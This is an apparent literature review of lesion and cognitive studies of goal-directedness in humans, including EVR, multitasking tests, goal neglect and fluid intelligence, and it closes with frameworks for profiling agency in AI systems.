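In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, an accountant who had been prudent and responsible at work and at home. When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour from his brain. The operation destroyed both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Scans showed no damage elsewhere.

According to *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017), EVR then lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised. He started an ill-advised business and went bankrupt. His long marriage ended, he quickly began a short relationship with a disreputable partner, and eventually he had to move in with his parents. Yet his scores were intact or superior on virtually every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and executive function (the control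 of one's own thought and action). The contrast was so great that people thought he was malingering.

Small decisions were also difficult for him. Eslinger and Damasio reported that he could take two hours to get ready for work, and that choosing a restaurant could take even longer. He would compare the menus, seating and atmosphere of several places, and drive to each to see how busy it was, but still be unable to choose. He would have scored high on planning if it were measured by the number of options he considered, but he couldn't bring the comparison to an end.

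When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later gave EVR social problems to solve on paper, he thought of solutions, predicted their consequences and reasoned about moral dilemmas at least as well as healthy people did. He seems to have kept the ability to predict outcomes but lost much of the ability to use those predictions to choose.

Damasio proposed that emotional reactions normally mark some options as bad before a person has finished thinking about them, and that EVR had lost these reactions. The best-known evidence comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks. In the original version, every card from a bad deck wins $100, but penalties total $1,250 per ten cards, for a net loss of $250. Every card from a good deck wins only $50, but penalties total $250 per ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Healthy people gradually move to the good decks, and their palms begin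 to sweat slightly before they draw from a bad one. Patients with ventromedial damage keep drawing from the bad decks and don't show this reaction. Schneider and Koenigs point out that damage to other parts of the frontal lobes can also lower scores, apparently for a different reason, so a low score isn't enough to identify the problem.

Studies of groups suggest that ventromedial damage affects several traits of goal-directedness at once. In the experiments that Schneider and Koenigs review, these patients

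- kept choosing a food after eating their fill of it, much as habitual rats keep pressing for a devalued reward (consequentialism)
- imagined future events that were closer to the present than those other people imagined, and discounted delayed rewards more steeply (scale)
- were more likely to prefer X to Y and Y to Z but then choose Z over X (one part of coherence)
- were slow to change their choices when the rewards for two options were swapped (flexibility)

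These traits can fail together without depending on one underlying ability, because a tumour or a burst blood vessel can damage neighbouring brain systems at once. Schneider and Koenigs note that the damaged area includes more than one structure and varies from patient to patient. Neuropsychologists therefore generally learn more from patients who lose one ability and keep another than from patients who lose both.

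The group studies also show that EVR was not typical in every respect. Other patients with ventromedial damage came up with fewer workable solutions than healthy people, both when planning how to save money and when dealing with situations such as being unable to pay a restaurant bill. The damage can also improve some decisions. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* (2021) describes MJ, a 59-year-old man with a professional qualification, whose personality changed after a brain haemorrhage damaged this region on both sides. In a betting task, healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, although it was irrelevant. MJ did this less, so he bet more effectively. A score based on this task would have placed him above a healthy person, even though his personality had changed enough to bring him to a clinic.

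### Simple tasks that nobody supervises

Standard tests may have missed EVR's problem because the examiner did much of the organising for him. An examiner explains the task, tells the patient when to begin, gives one problem at a time and says when to stop. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess therefore designed two tests in which every task was easy but the patient had to organise them.

In the Six Elements Test, a person has 15 minutes for three kinds of task: describing a route aloud, doing arithmetic and writing down the names of pictured objects. Each kind has two parts, making six tasks in all, and the person must not do the two parts of one kind in succession. There isn't enough time to finish everything, and the early items in each task score more points than the later ones, so a person scores more by doing some of all six.

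Suppose the first ten items in each part are worth 3 points each, later ones are worth 1, and someone completes 90 items in the 15 minutes. If she does 15 items from each of the six parts, she earns 6 × (10 × 3 + 5 × 1) = 210 points. If she does 45 items from each of only two parts, she earns 2 × (10 × 3 + 35 × 1) = 130. The difference comes entirely from failing to switch between parts, since her arithmetic and naming are just as good in both cases.

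The Multiple Errands Test takes place in a shopping street. The person has to buy a few cheap items (a brown loaf, for example), be at a certain place at a certain time, and find out several facts to write on a postcard. They must also follow rules, such as spending as little as possible and entering shops only to buy something. Observers follow the person and record inefficiencies, broken rules, misunderstandings and unfinished tasks.

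Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, gave both tests to three people with frontal lobe damage from accidents. All three had IQs of about 120 or above, higher than roughly nine people in ten, and did well on tests of perception and language. All three had severe difficulty with both new tests and typically spent too long on one task. Two of them did well on various other tests of frontal lobe function, so for those two, at least, the difficulty was not part of a general decline.

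Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients could form an intention but couldn't reactivate it after a delay without a visible cue. A person doing arithmetic can see the next sum on the page, but she has to remember without a cue when to switch to naming pictures. Most errands outside the laboratory also lack a cue. A shopper passing a bakery, for example, may see nothing to remind her of the postcard.

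Three patients with head injuries can't show which damage is responsible, because a blow to the head affects many areas and the original report gives few details of the injuries. Tranel and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, repeated both tests with 34 patients with stable, well-mapped brain damage and 20 healthy people.

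| Group | People | Six Elements: average number of tasks attempted | Multiple Errands: average number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal damage | 9 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Other prefrontal damage | 8 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Damage outside the prefrontal cortex | 17 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| No brain damage | 20 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

Patients with ventromedial damage made more than twice as many errors in the shopping centre as healthy people, although the groups didn't differ significantly on intelligence, card sorting or any other standard measure. On the Six Elements Test, the differences between groups could have been due to chance, so the patients don't seem to have difficulty with every open-ended task. Their difficulty in the shopping centre may depend on distractions or on dealing with strangers, or the Six Elements Test may be too crude to detect a difference between groups of this size.

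Neither test correlated significantly with IQ or memory among the 34 patients. But with so few people, a real correlation of 0.3 would often go undetected, so intelligence may still help somewhat. Performance did correlate with card sorting and with a test of switching between numbers and letters, each of which accounted for roughly 20% to 35% of the variation on some measures. Tranel and colleagues concluded that the new tests were too laborious and separated the groups too weakly to be used routinely for diagnosing individual patients.

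It is also unclear where the crucial damage lies. The ventromedial group made significantly more errors than the healthy people and the patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex, but not demonstrably more than patients with other prefrontal damage. *Strategy application disorder* (Burgess, 2000) instead links multitasking to several areas, each contributing to a different aspect of performance. These include Brodmann area 10, at the very front of the brain, and the upper outer part of the right frontal lobe. *The role of Area 10 (BA10) in human multitasking* (2011) supports the link to area 10, since among patients with frontal damage, only the group whose damage included that area had trouble multitasking. If several areas each contribute something different, even "organising one's actions" is too broad to be a single trait.

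### Whether puzzle planning and daily organisation fail together

Shallice had already designed a purer test of planning, the Tower of London, which he published in 1982. It uses three coloured beads and three pegs, which have room for three beads, two beads and one bead. The person has to turn one arrangement into another, moving one bead at a time, in as few moves as possible.

For example, suppose that the tall peg holds a green bead with a red bead on top, the middle peg holds a blue bead and the short peg is empty. The task is to swap red and green. The shortest solution has four moves:

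1. Move red to the short peg.
2. Move green to the middle peg, on top of blue.
3. Move red back to the tall peg.
4. Move green on top of red.

The first move takes red off the peg where it has to end up, so someone who only makes moves that look like progress will get stuck. Shallice found that patients with damage to the front of the left hemisphere solved fewer problems than patients with damage elsewhere, and he interpreted this as impaired planning.

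The interpretation is open to doubt because a low score might reflect either poor planning or difficulty resisting an obvious move. In 1995 Vinod Goel and Jordan Grafman tested patients with frontal damage on the Tower of Hanoi, an older puzzle of the same kind, and argued that the patients failed because they didn't see or couldn't accept the need to move a disc away from its goal. A person could look several moves ahead and still fail for this reason.

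People who have trouble organising their daily lives don't always do badly on laboratory tests of planning. According to Tranel and colleagues, patients with ventromedial damage often perform normally on the Tower of London, a planning test that uses beads, and on similar tests. Some with the worst problems in daily life get excellent laboratory results. Burgess likewise reports striking dissociations between multitasking and two of the most common tests of executive function, card sorting and listing words that begin with a given letter.

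A patient with the opposite pattern would fail the bead puzzle but manage a morning of errands. Such people may well exist, since errands rarely require planning four moves ahead, but Shallice's 1982 study didn't include a test of daily organisation. The evidence shows that daily organisation can fail while puzzle planning survives, but not whether the reverse can happen. Someone who thinks goal-directedness is a single scale could reply that a morning of errands is harder than moving beads. This is less convincing for the Six Elements Test, whose individual tasks are trivial for someone with an IQ of 120, though having to manage six of them could still make the test hard.

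The Tower of London also keeps the final arrangement in view and makes every wrong move visible, whereas someone running errands has to remember the goals, decide when to act on each and notice without help that one is unfinished. Ngo's definition of planning fits the Tower of London well, but it doesn't cover remembering to carry out the plan, which is closer to what he calls coherence.

### Using whatever is within reach

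Other patients carry out actions that serve no goal of their own. In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients with frontal damage who picked up and used any object he put in front of them, without being asked. When he offered a patient several pairs of glasses one after another, the patient put each new pair on over the last. Lhermitte called this utilisation behaviour.

Lhermitte (1986), in *Human autonomy and the frontal lobes. Part II*, observed two patients in everyday places, including a doctor's office, a garden and an apartment. When shown a bedroom, one of them undressed and got into bed. Lhermitte named the condition environmental dependency syndrome because the surroundings seemed to determine what the patient did. Each action was skilful and suited to the object, so the patients could still pursue a goal, but they had lost the ability to disregard one that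 the situation suggested.

Some of this behaviour may just be cooperation, since a person whose doctor silently puts a jug and a glass in his hands may conclude that the doctor wants him to pour. In *The origins of utilisation behaviour*, Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989) studied a patient who also used nearby objects while he was supposed to be doing something else. They called this the incidental form, and distinguished it from an induced form that appears only with Lhermitte's procedure. Only the incidental form is clear evidence that a patient can't resist an object, because a patient with the induced form may be trying to please the doctor.

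The patient did this most often in the short gaps between tasks. During tasks, he did it more when he was listening and speaking than when his eyes and hands were busy. So his ability to resist varied with what else he was doing. An examiner who kept him busy with puzzles would have seen much less of the problem than one who left him alone with a few objects for a minute.

Besnard and colleagues, in *Contrôle exécutif et comportement d'utilisation d'objets*, argue that utilisation behaviour is dissociable from weak executive function and not simply a result of it. It's also an unreliable sign of frontal damage, since groups of patients with frontal damage don't always show more of it than patients with temporal lobe damage or healthy people.

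### Starting nothing without a prompt

In the 1980s Dominique Laplane and colleagues in Paris described patients with almost the opposite problem. They had damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, deep structures closely connected to the frontal lobes. One of the first had been an active man before a severe reaction to a wasp sting. Afterwards he could spend hours doing nothing, without being bored or distressed, and said that his mind was blank. Yet he did things normally when asked, and his intelligence was largely intact. Laplane called the condition loss of psychic self-activation.

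Another of Laplane's patients stood with his hands on a lawnmower, unable to begin mowing, until his son told him to move. Like Lhermitte's patients with utilisation behaviour, he depended on something outside himself to get him to act, but his deficit was different. Those patients need only an object to prompt them and can't resist using it, whereas this man was already holding the mower and still needed an instruction.

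Laplane's patients also lacked the tendency to act without being asked, which none of Ngo's six traits covers. A system might be able to consider long plans, judge their outcomes and revise them when circumstances change, and still do nothing until somebody asks. The closest trait on the lists described earlier is independent operation, one of the three in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*.

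Whether a patient starts an activity unprompted may depend on the activity. In *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage*, Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues describe PG, a woman whose brain infection destroyed large parts of both frontal lobes and damaged the temporal lobes. She alternated between apathy and impulsiveness, and was seen to act of her own accord only to satisfy an increased appetite or to play games. A single score for initiative would make PG look moderately impaired, even though she started some activities readily and others not at all.

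Laplane's syndrome is also a human example of goal-directedness that depends on a group. A patient and a relative who says "now mow the lawn" can together get through a day that the patient couldn't manage alone. Someone who starts nothing won't pursue a harmful plan of his own, but with such prompting he might carry out somebody else's. EVR presents a different risk, because he started ventures readily and lost his savings despite his high IQ.

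### What researchers tested and what they assumed

These cases suggest that people can lose at least four components of goal-directedness: starting an action, planning it, holding an intention until it's time to act, and resisting irrelevant actions. In the table, "tested" means researchers used a formal test, "seen" means the evidence comes from watching or questioning the patient, and "assumed" means nobody reported a problem. "Planning" refers to structured laboratory tests.

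| Patients | Starting | Planning | Holding an intention | Resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVR | Seen: intact | Tested: intact | Seen: impaired | Assumed intact |
| Shallice and Burgess's three patients | Seen: intact | Tested: intact in two | Tested: impaired | Assumed intact |
| Shallice's left frontal patients (Tower of London) | Assumed intact | Tested: impaired | Unknown | Unknown |
| The patient with incidental utilisation behaviour | Seen: intact | Unknown | Unknown | Tested: impaired |
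| Laplane's patients | Seen: impaired | Assumed intact | Assumed intact | Seen: intact |

Each column has at least one impaired entry, but no row has a formal test in every column. The best-supported separation is between planning and holding an intention, because Shallice and Burgess tested both in the same people. The evidence that starting or resisting can be lost on its own is weaker. Laplane's patients did well when prompted, but that doesn't show that they could have kept six tasks in mind for 15 minutes without help. If a person never starts a second task, we can't tell whether he would have remembered it.

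Researchers also chose these patients because they were unusual. EVR became famous because he remained intelligent while becoming disorganised, and he would not have merited a case report if he had declined in both. Even if intelligence and organisation had a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 across the population, about 200 people in every million would be in the top tenth for intelligence and the bottom twentieth for organisation. A handful of published cases is therefore compatible with such a correlation, and is almost no evidence about whether the two are statistically separable.

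The cases are better evidence of causal separability. After surgeons removed part of his brain, EVR no longer managed his life well, though his intelligence remained superior. Nobody seems to have recorded his scores before he became ill, so he may have lost some intelligence too, but any loss was small compared with what happened to the rest of his life.

His case also withstands the objection about difficulty better than one might expect. One of the Shallice and Burgess patients does better on the IQ test than a healthy person of average intelligence, but worse on the errands. This meets Shallice's stricter requirement for a double dissociation, so the two tests must measure at least partly different things, however hard either is. We can't tell from this comparison what else the errands require, but emotional control is one candidate. Tranel and colleagues cite earlier work from their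 own laboratory in which emotional disturbances accounted for a large part of the everyday problems of patients with ventromedial damage.

The neurologist Marsel Mesulam suggested in 1986 that some patients with frontal damage seem normal in a doctor's office because the office provides the structure they lack. Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2009) mainly blame the standard tests, which leave out important functions that an office test could include, such as remembering to do things later, multitasking and understanding what other people think. If they are right, clinicians need better tests, whereas on Mesulam's view clinicians may also have to test patients outside the office. The Six Elements Test favours the view of Burgess and colleagues, because it revealed the original three patients' problem indoors. The 2007 results fit Mesulam's view better, since the clearest differences between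 groups appeared only in the shopping centre.

These patients may have been less intelligent than their IQs suggested. IQ tests partly measure vocabulary and other knowledge acquired before the injury, so a patient could score well despite having lost some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems.

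## How far goal maintenance is the same thing as fluid intelligence

The neuroscientist John Duncan built a theory on this doubt. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call whatever lies behind this tendency general intelligence. Conventional IQ tests such as the Wechsler scale estimate it by averaging many subtests, including vocabulary. Raven's matrices, a common test of fluid intelligence, depend much less on prior knowledge. Each problem is a grid of geometric figures with one missing, and the person works out which figure completes the pattern.

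Duncan, Burgess and Emslie (1995), in *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions*, studied frontal patients with superior Wechsler IQs and found that their fluid intelligence scores were 20 to 60 points lower. A gap of 40 points would put someone with a Wechsler IQ of 125 at 85 in fluid intelligence, below about five people in six. If Duncan is right, patients like EVR may show only that old knowledge survives damage to a single ability, which people use both to solve new problems and to carry out their intentions. Such patients may therefore not be evidence that intelligence and organisation are separate.

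The 1995 study included only three frontal patients, who had the gap, and five patients with damage elsewhere, who didn't. Not every frontal patient has the gap. Tranel and colleagues later found no significant difference between frontal and other patients on a matrix test from the Wechsler scale.

### Knowing a rule and not following it

Duncan's main evidence that one ability does both jobs comes from goal neglect, which means failing to act on a requirement that one has understood and can state. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria had described this in patients with major frontal damage. Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, linked it to general intelligence, using a task that also produces neglect in healthy people:

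1. The screen tells the person to watch either the left or the right side.
2. Pairs of characters appear side by side in quick succession. The person reads aloud the letters on the watched side and ignores the numbers.
3. Near the end, a plus or minus sign appears. A plus means "watch the right side from now on", and a minus means "watch the left".
4. A few more pairs appear and the trial ends.

Someone who neglects the sign goes on reading from the same side. This is correct when the sign points to that side, so only trials where it points to the other side can show neglect. The experimenters checked before the task that people understood the instructions, and asked about them again afterwards. Some people ignored the sign on trial after trial but could still say what it meant.

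Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, separated neglect from forgetting more carefully. They taught 88 healthy adults two tasks, each with five rules about which key to press for which display. Participants had to correctly answer a question about every rule before starting, then did 16 practice trials and 40 real ones, and answered the questions again. Duncan and colleagues counted a rule as neglected if the person responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials that called for it. By this standard, people neglected 28% of the rules, and in 65% of those cases they could still state the rule at the end.

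The average score for following the rules had a correlation of 0.57 with fluid intelligence. When Duncan and colleagues left out every rule that a person couldn't describe at the end, the correlation was still 0.57, so forgetting wasn't responsible for it. Neither test is perfectly reliable, and random error in either one weakens the correlation between them. The usual correction divides by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

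corrected correlation = 0.57 / √(0.87 × 0.79) ≈ 0.69

Even in Duncan's own task, goal maintenance and fluid intelligence are closely related but not interchangeable. A correlation of 0.69 means that fluid intelligence accounts for slightly less than half of the differences between people in following the rules (0.69² ≈ 0.48).

### Long instructions and simple trials

Duncan's experiments suggested that whether people neglect a rule depends more on the length of the instructions than on how much they have to do at that moment. In a study published in 2008, people neglected a rule more often if the experimenters had also described other rules, even when they knew they wouldn't need the others for the current set of trials. The trials were no harder. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* reports a similar result. People learned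 either two or four rules but only ever had to apply one at a time, and they missed more targets when they had learned four.

Duncan's explanation is that a person has to turn instructions into a mental program before starting. The program divides the task into parts and links each rule to the situation that calls for it. If there are too many rules, some don't become a working part of it. The person can still recite such a rule, because that requires only memory of the instructions, but seeing the plus sign doesn't lead to the switch. Solving a Raven's problem also means dividing something unfamiliar into parts and dealing with each in turn, so Duncan expects people who are poor at building these programs to do badly on both tasks.

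He later revised part of this account. Bhandari and Duncan found in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* that when a task divides naturally into separate parts, neglect depends on each part's complexity, not on the total number of rules. Ten rules in two clear groups of five may therefore cause less neglect than the same ten in a single list.

Goal neglect may also have more than one cause. *Characterising goal neglect by investigating the effects of complexity and task structure* (Biondo, 2018) examined when people made their errors. Errors early in a task looked mostly like failures to build the rule into the program. Later errors looked more like failures to keep watching for the cue, and they were more common when people had practised for a long time and the cue was rare. The results on trial difficulty were mixed, so the load at the moment of acting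 may matter in some circumstances. Someone could be good at setting up a new task but poor at staying alert for a rare signal, and a single neglect score would not show the difference.

### Patients and healthy people with equal fluid intelligence

Duncan's theory predicts that if frontal patients do badly on a test only because they have lost fluid intelligence, they will do as well on it as healthy people with the same fluid intelligence. *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) checked this for a range of tests. The researchers gave card sorting and word fluency (listing words that begin with a given letter) to 44 frontal patients and 33 healthy people. They gave the other tests to 21 of the patients and a separate group of 25 healthy people.

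The Hotel task, which is based on the Six Elements Test, was the most lifelike. A person has 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as sorting coins and proofreading, and there isn't enough time to finish them. Ideally they would spend three minutes on each, and the score is the total number of seconds by which they depart from this. Someone who spent five minutes on each of three jobs and never started the other two would score 3 × 120 + 2 × 180 = 720.

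| Test | Patients | Healthy people | Significant gap after adjusting for fluid intelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Word fluency (words in three minutes) | 34.1 | 42.1 | No, but borderline |
| Iowa Gambling Task (good minus bad cards) | −1 | 14 | No |
| Hotel (seconds from ideal) | 585 | 319 | Yes |
| Ending a sentence with an unrelated word (out of 6) | 3.9 | 5.0 | Yes |
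| Explaining proverbs (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Spotting tactless remarks in stories (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |
| Tapping after one tap but not after two (out of 3) | 2.5 | 2.9 | Yes |

The adjustment estimates how much of the gap between the groups' scores would be expected from their difference in fluid intelligence, and subtracts it. For example, the patients who did card sorting averaged 13 points lower in fluid intelligence than the other group and made about five more errors. The published averages and correlation imply roughly one extra error for every three points, so the loss of fluid intelligence accounts for about four of the five errors.

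Trail making, in which a person draws a line from 1 to A to 2 to B and so on, belongs with card sorting. Roca, Manes and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia*, report that loss of fluid intelligence explained the trail-making deficit both in their earlier work on frontal disorders and in 15 people with schizophrenia. The schizophrenia result is less convincing than it looks because their measure of fluid intelligence combined several tests, including an easier version of trail making, so adjusting for it may also have removed some skill specific to the task. The deficit on the Hotel task remained after this adjustment in this group too.

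Roca and Duncan's group also tested a rival idea, that fluid intelligence is only an average of many separate abilities. Suppose it is the average of two, X and Y, and a patient who had 60 on each loses 20 points of X. Her fluid intelligence is now 50. A healthy person with the same fluid intelligence might have 50 on both, so the patient should beat him on Y. Roca and colleagues found little sign of such advantages, which supports Duncan's view of a single ability. But they point out that the advantage shrinks as the number of abilities grows. With ten abilities, losing 20 points of one would put the patient only two points ahead on each of the others, too little for a study of this size to detect.

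### What the adjustment can't settle

A gap that is no longer statistically significant may still exist. In word fluency, the patients produced eight fewer words than healthy people, and the published figures imply that a gap of about three words remained after the adjustment. A larger study might well have found that remaining gap significant.

Other groups have found deficits that fluid intelligence doesn't explain. Chan, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, compared 39 frontal patients with 46 healthy people. The patients produced 31 words on average, and the healthy people produced 50. The patients were also slower on the Stroop test, in which a person sees the word "red" in blue ink and has to say "blue". Both gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for scores on Raven's matrices. Cipolotti,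 Molenberghs and colleagues (2020), in *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex*, likewise concluded from a study of 53 frontal patients that fluid intelligence can't account for poor fluency. They counted four earlier studies that supported Duncan's view and one that supported theirs.

The studies may disagree partly because they tested different patients. Damage to the left frontal lobe, especially to an area important for speech, tends to harm fluency most. Roca and colleagues note that only two of their left-sided patients had much damage in part of that area. In the study by Chan and colleagues, patients with left frontal damage produced 27 words and those with right frontal damage produced 38, although their scores on Raven's matrices did not differ significantly.

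The choice of intelligence test also matters. The London group that includes Cipolotti and Chan had earlier found that right frontal damage lowered scores on Raven's matrices, while left frontal damage lowered scores on a verbal test of fluid intelligence. If this is right, adjusting for Raven's scores corrects too little for patients who have lost verbal reasoning, and their poor fluency will look more independent of intelligence than it is. Fluid intelligence would also have at least two parts.

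Random error in the intelligence test could produce a false result in the same direction, because the adjustment would remove too little and a deficit caused by low fluid intelligence may seem to survive. This is unlikely to explain the Hotel result. Hotel scores correlated only 0.25 with fluid intelligence, so even if the patients were a full standard deviation lower in fluid intelligence, they would be expected to score about 0.3 standard deviations worse on the Hotel task, after allowing for error in the intelligence test. They scored more than one standard deviation worse.

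If the same lesions impair two separate abilities, patients who have lost more of one will tend to have lost more of the other. Adjusting for the first then leads to the opposite mistake, because it hides a real deficit in the second. Lesions can't explain a correlation among healthy people, so the goal-neglect experiments are better evidence of a common ability than the patients' card sorting.

Statistical adjustment cannot show whether goal maintenance depends on fluid intelligence or the reverse. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* discusses the proposal that tests of self-control have something in common because they all require people to keep a goal active and let it guide what they do. Raven's matrices may require this as well. If poor goal maintenance lowers a patient's score on the matrices, adjusting for that score removes part of the deficit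 that researchers are looking for.

In *Binet's Error*, Anderson (2017) offers a rival explanation of general intelligence, in which differences in IQ between people depend on processing speed, while the control of thought and action explains why children get better at such tests as they grow up. In one task, people see two lines for a fraction of a second and judge which is longer. The viewing time they need correlates at about 0.5 with IQ. This is nearly as strong as the 0.57 correlation between rule-following and fluid intelligence, although judging the lines requires almost no memory for rules. The correlation with rule-following is therefore weak evidence that fluid intelligence consists of building mental programs.

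### Which damage lowers fluid intelligence

If fluid intelligence and goal maintenance are one ability, damage to the same brain regions should impair both. Duncan has proposed that fluid intelligence depends on the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become active during many kinds of difficult task. Woolgar, Parr and colleagues, in *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage*, supported this with evidence from patients.

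The largest study of the question, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022), found evidence against this view. It used Raven's matrices to test 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain, 146 of whom had frontal damage, and 165 healthy people. Only the frontal patients did worse than the healthy people, and those with right frontal damage did worse than those with left. Damage to the multiple-demand network made no difference to the scores.

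Mapping abilities in this way is difficult because lesions have typical shapes. A stroke, for example, destroys the tissue that one artery supplies. If that tissue always includes regions P and Q, damage to Q will predict poor reasoning as well as damage to P does, even if only P matters for reasoning. Cipolotti and colleagues therefore modelled two networks at once, one for regions that tend to be damaged together and one for regions where damage is associated with low scores. They still found a distinct link between damage to the right frontal lobe and low scores.

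Their evidence against Duncan's network is weaker than their evidence for the right frontal lobe. Only 23 of the 176 patients with usable scans had no damage to the network, so the comparison group was small. They also measured damage to the network as the share of each patient's lesion that fell inside it. A 2 ml lesion entirely inside the network therefore scores 100%, while a 40 ml lesion half inside it scores 50%, although the second destroys ten times as much of the network.

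Another 2022 study, *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues), used the volume of damaged tissue instead. Patients with more damage to the network had lower fluid intelligence, with a correlation of −0.53 among all 32 patients and −0.39 without the nine who had taken part in the earlier research. *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function* (Barbey, Colom and colleagues) linked general intelligence in 182 patients to a network mainly on the left. But it used the Wechsler scale, which includes verbal subtests, so it wasn't measuring quite the same thing. We therefore don't know the location of fluid intelligence well enough to tell whether it shares its brain regions with goal maintenance.

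### Multitasking as a separate component

Smith and colleagues, including Duncan and Roca, also returned to the Hotel task. They gave a nine-minute version with three jobs to 32 patients with damage in various parts of the brain and 30 healthy people. The patients missed the ideal by 335 seconds and the healthy people by 158, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for fluid intelligence. The Hotel deficit has now remained after this adjustment in several groups of patients, which makes it the best evidence that some part of goal maintenance is separate from fluid intelligence.

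Goal neglect and the Hotel task both involve failing to do something one intended, yet only goal neglect is closely related to fluid intelligence. One difference is that the goal-neglect task provides a visible cue, which Shallice and Burgess thought their patients needed, and the Hotel task doesn't. Building a rule into a plan and remembering to change jobs without a cue may be different abilities.

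Smith and colleagues tested one version of this idea, that patients become so absorbed in a task that they find it hard to leave. People judged either a picture or a word, depending on a small change in a shape on the screen, and had to switch after 4, 6 or 12 trials of the same kind. Healthy people switched as fast after 12 trials as after 4, but patients took about two-thirds of a second longer after 12, and fluid intelligence didn't explain this either. So absorption may be a real problem for patients. A missing cue can't be the whole explanation, because this task had a cue, though it was deliberately hard to notice and the patients may have stopped looking for it.

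How much patients struggled to switch after 12 trials was uncorrelated (−0.01) with how badly they divided their time in the Hotel task. If absorption caused the Hotel deficit, the two should have been correlated. The Hotel task also correlated only weakly with a third test, in which people answered questions about everyday situations. The patients with the worst overall results had damage scattered across the brain. Smith and colleagues concluded that lifelike tasks may not depend on any special ability that they share. Such tasks combine many processes, so brain damage can disrupt them in many ways, and two patients may fail the same task for different reasons.

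The 2010 study had suggested the opposite. Roca and colleagues found that the deficits left after the adjustment tended to occur together across their five tests, and were worse in patients with more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe. But the correlations between these deficits were weak, with a median of 0.14 among the patients. The sample of 32 patients was also too small to rule out a common ability.

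Goal maintenance and fluid intelligence overlap but are not the same. The overlap is strongest when people have to follow unfamiliar rules and weakest when they have to decide how to divide their time. Multitasking is the strongest candidate for a separate component, but it may be several abilities that the same tasks happen to require. A doctor who knew only a patient's score on Raven's matrices could reasonably guess how well she would do at card sorting, but would learn little about whether she could get through five simple jobs in a morning.

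## Agency profiles for AI systems

Researchers who profile AI systems usually call the whole property agency and treat goal-directedness as one part of it. Their sense of goal-directedness is therefore narrower than Ngo's, which covers six traits.

Much of this work draws on the same list. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to draw attention to harms from machine-learning systems that people don't fully control. They didn't define agency, but named four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

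- underspecification: how far a system can achieve a goal without instructions about how to do it
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between
- goal-directedness: how far it acts as if it had a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning: how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or makes predictions a long way ahead

Someone who compiles a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write everything up. A more agentic system needs only the topic. The goal is the same, but the person gives fewer instructions and no longer takes part in each step.

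Chan and colleagues left autonomy off the list because they thought it combined several things they wanted to keep apart. They call many factory robots autonomous but not agents, since the robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. Their fourth item also combines two things, prediction and decision-making, so a climate model that makes predictions for the next century would satisfy part of it without making any decisions.

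*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, adopts all four characteristics on the list as its working description. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, names the list as one inspiration for a different list of five. Later lists contain similar items partly because the researchers had read the same paper, so the overlap is only weak evidence that these are the natural parts of agency.

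### Dung's five dimensions

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung keeps goal-directedness and takes planning and efficacy from Chan and colleagues, who call efficacy "directness of impact". He also restores autonomy and adds intentionality, which means acting for reasons.

| Dimension | Minimal level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks or maintains certain states in many situations | Goal-directed control, which devaluation experiments test |
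| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour | Also learns, and develops goals its designer didn't give it |
| Efficacy | Controls a virtual environment, or a physical one under supervision | Acts on the physical world without help or monitoring |
| Planning | Has learned to value some outcomes for what they lead to | Makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | No separate minimal level | Has beliefs, and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them |

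A bacterium is minimally goal-directed by this standard because it reliably avoids harmful substances. A chess program is too, because we can predict its moves better if we suppose that it wants to capture the queen. A pocket calculator is not, because it doesn't keep seeking any state. Dung relies on Dennett's intentional stance only for the minimal level. The high level depends on how the system chooses its actions.

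Dung gives two reasons not to treat agency as a single property. First, people use the idea to explain many different things. Philosophers mostly have intentional action in mind, while some biologists and cognitive scientists mean the kind of goal pursuit found in every living thing, and no single account explains all of these. Second, a yes-or-no account conveys little. Whether it counts nearly every animal and AI system as an agent or only humans, it can't describe how animals and AI systems differ from one another.

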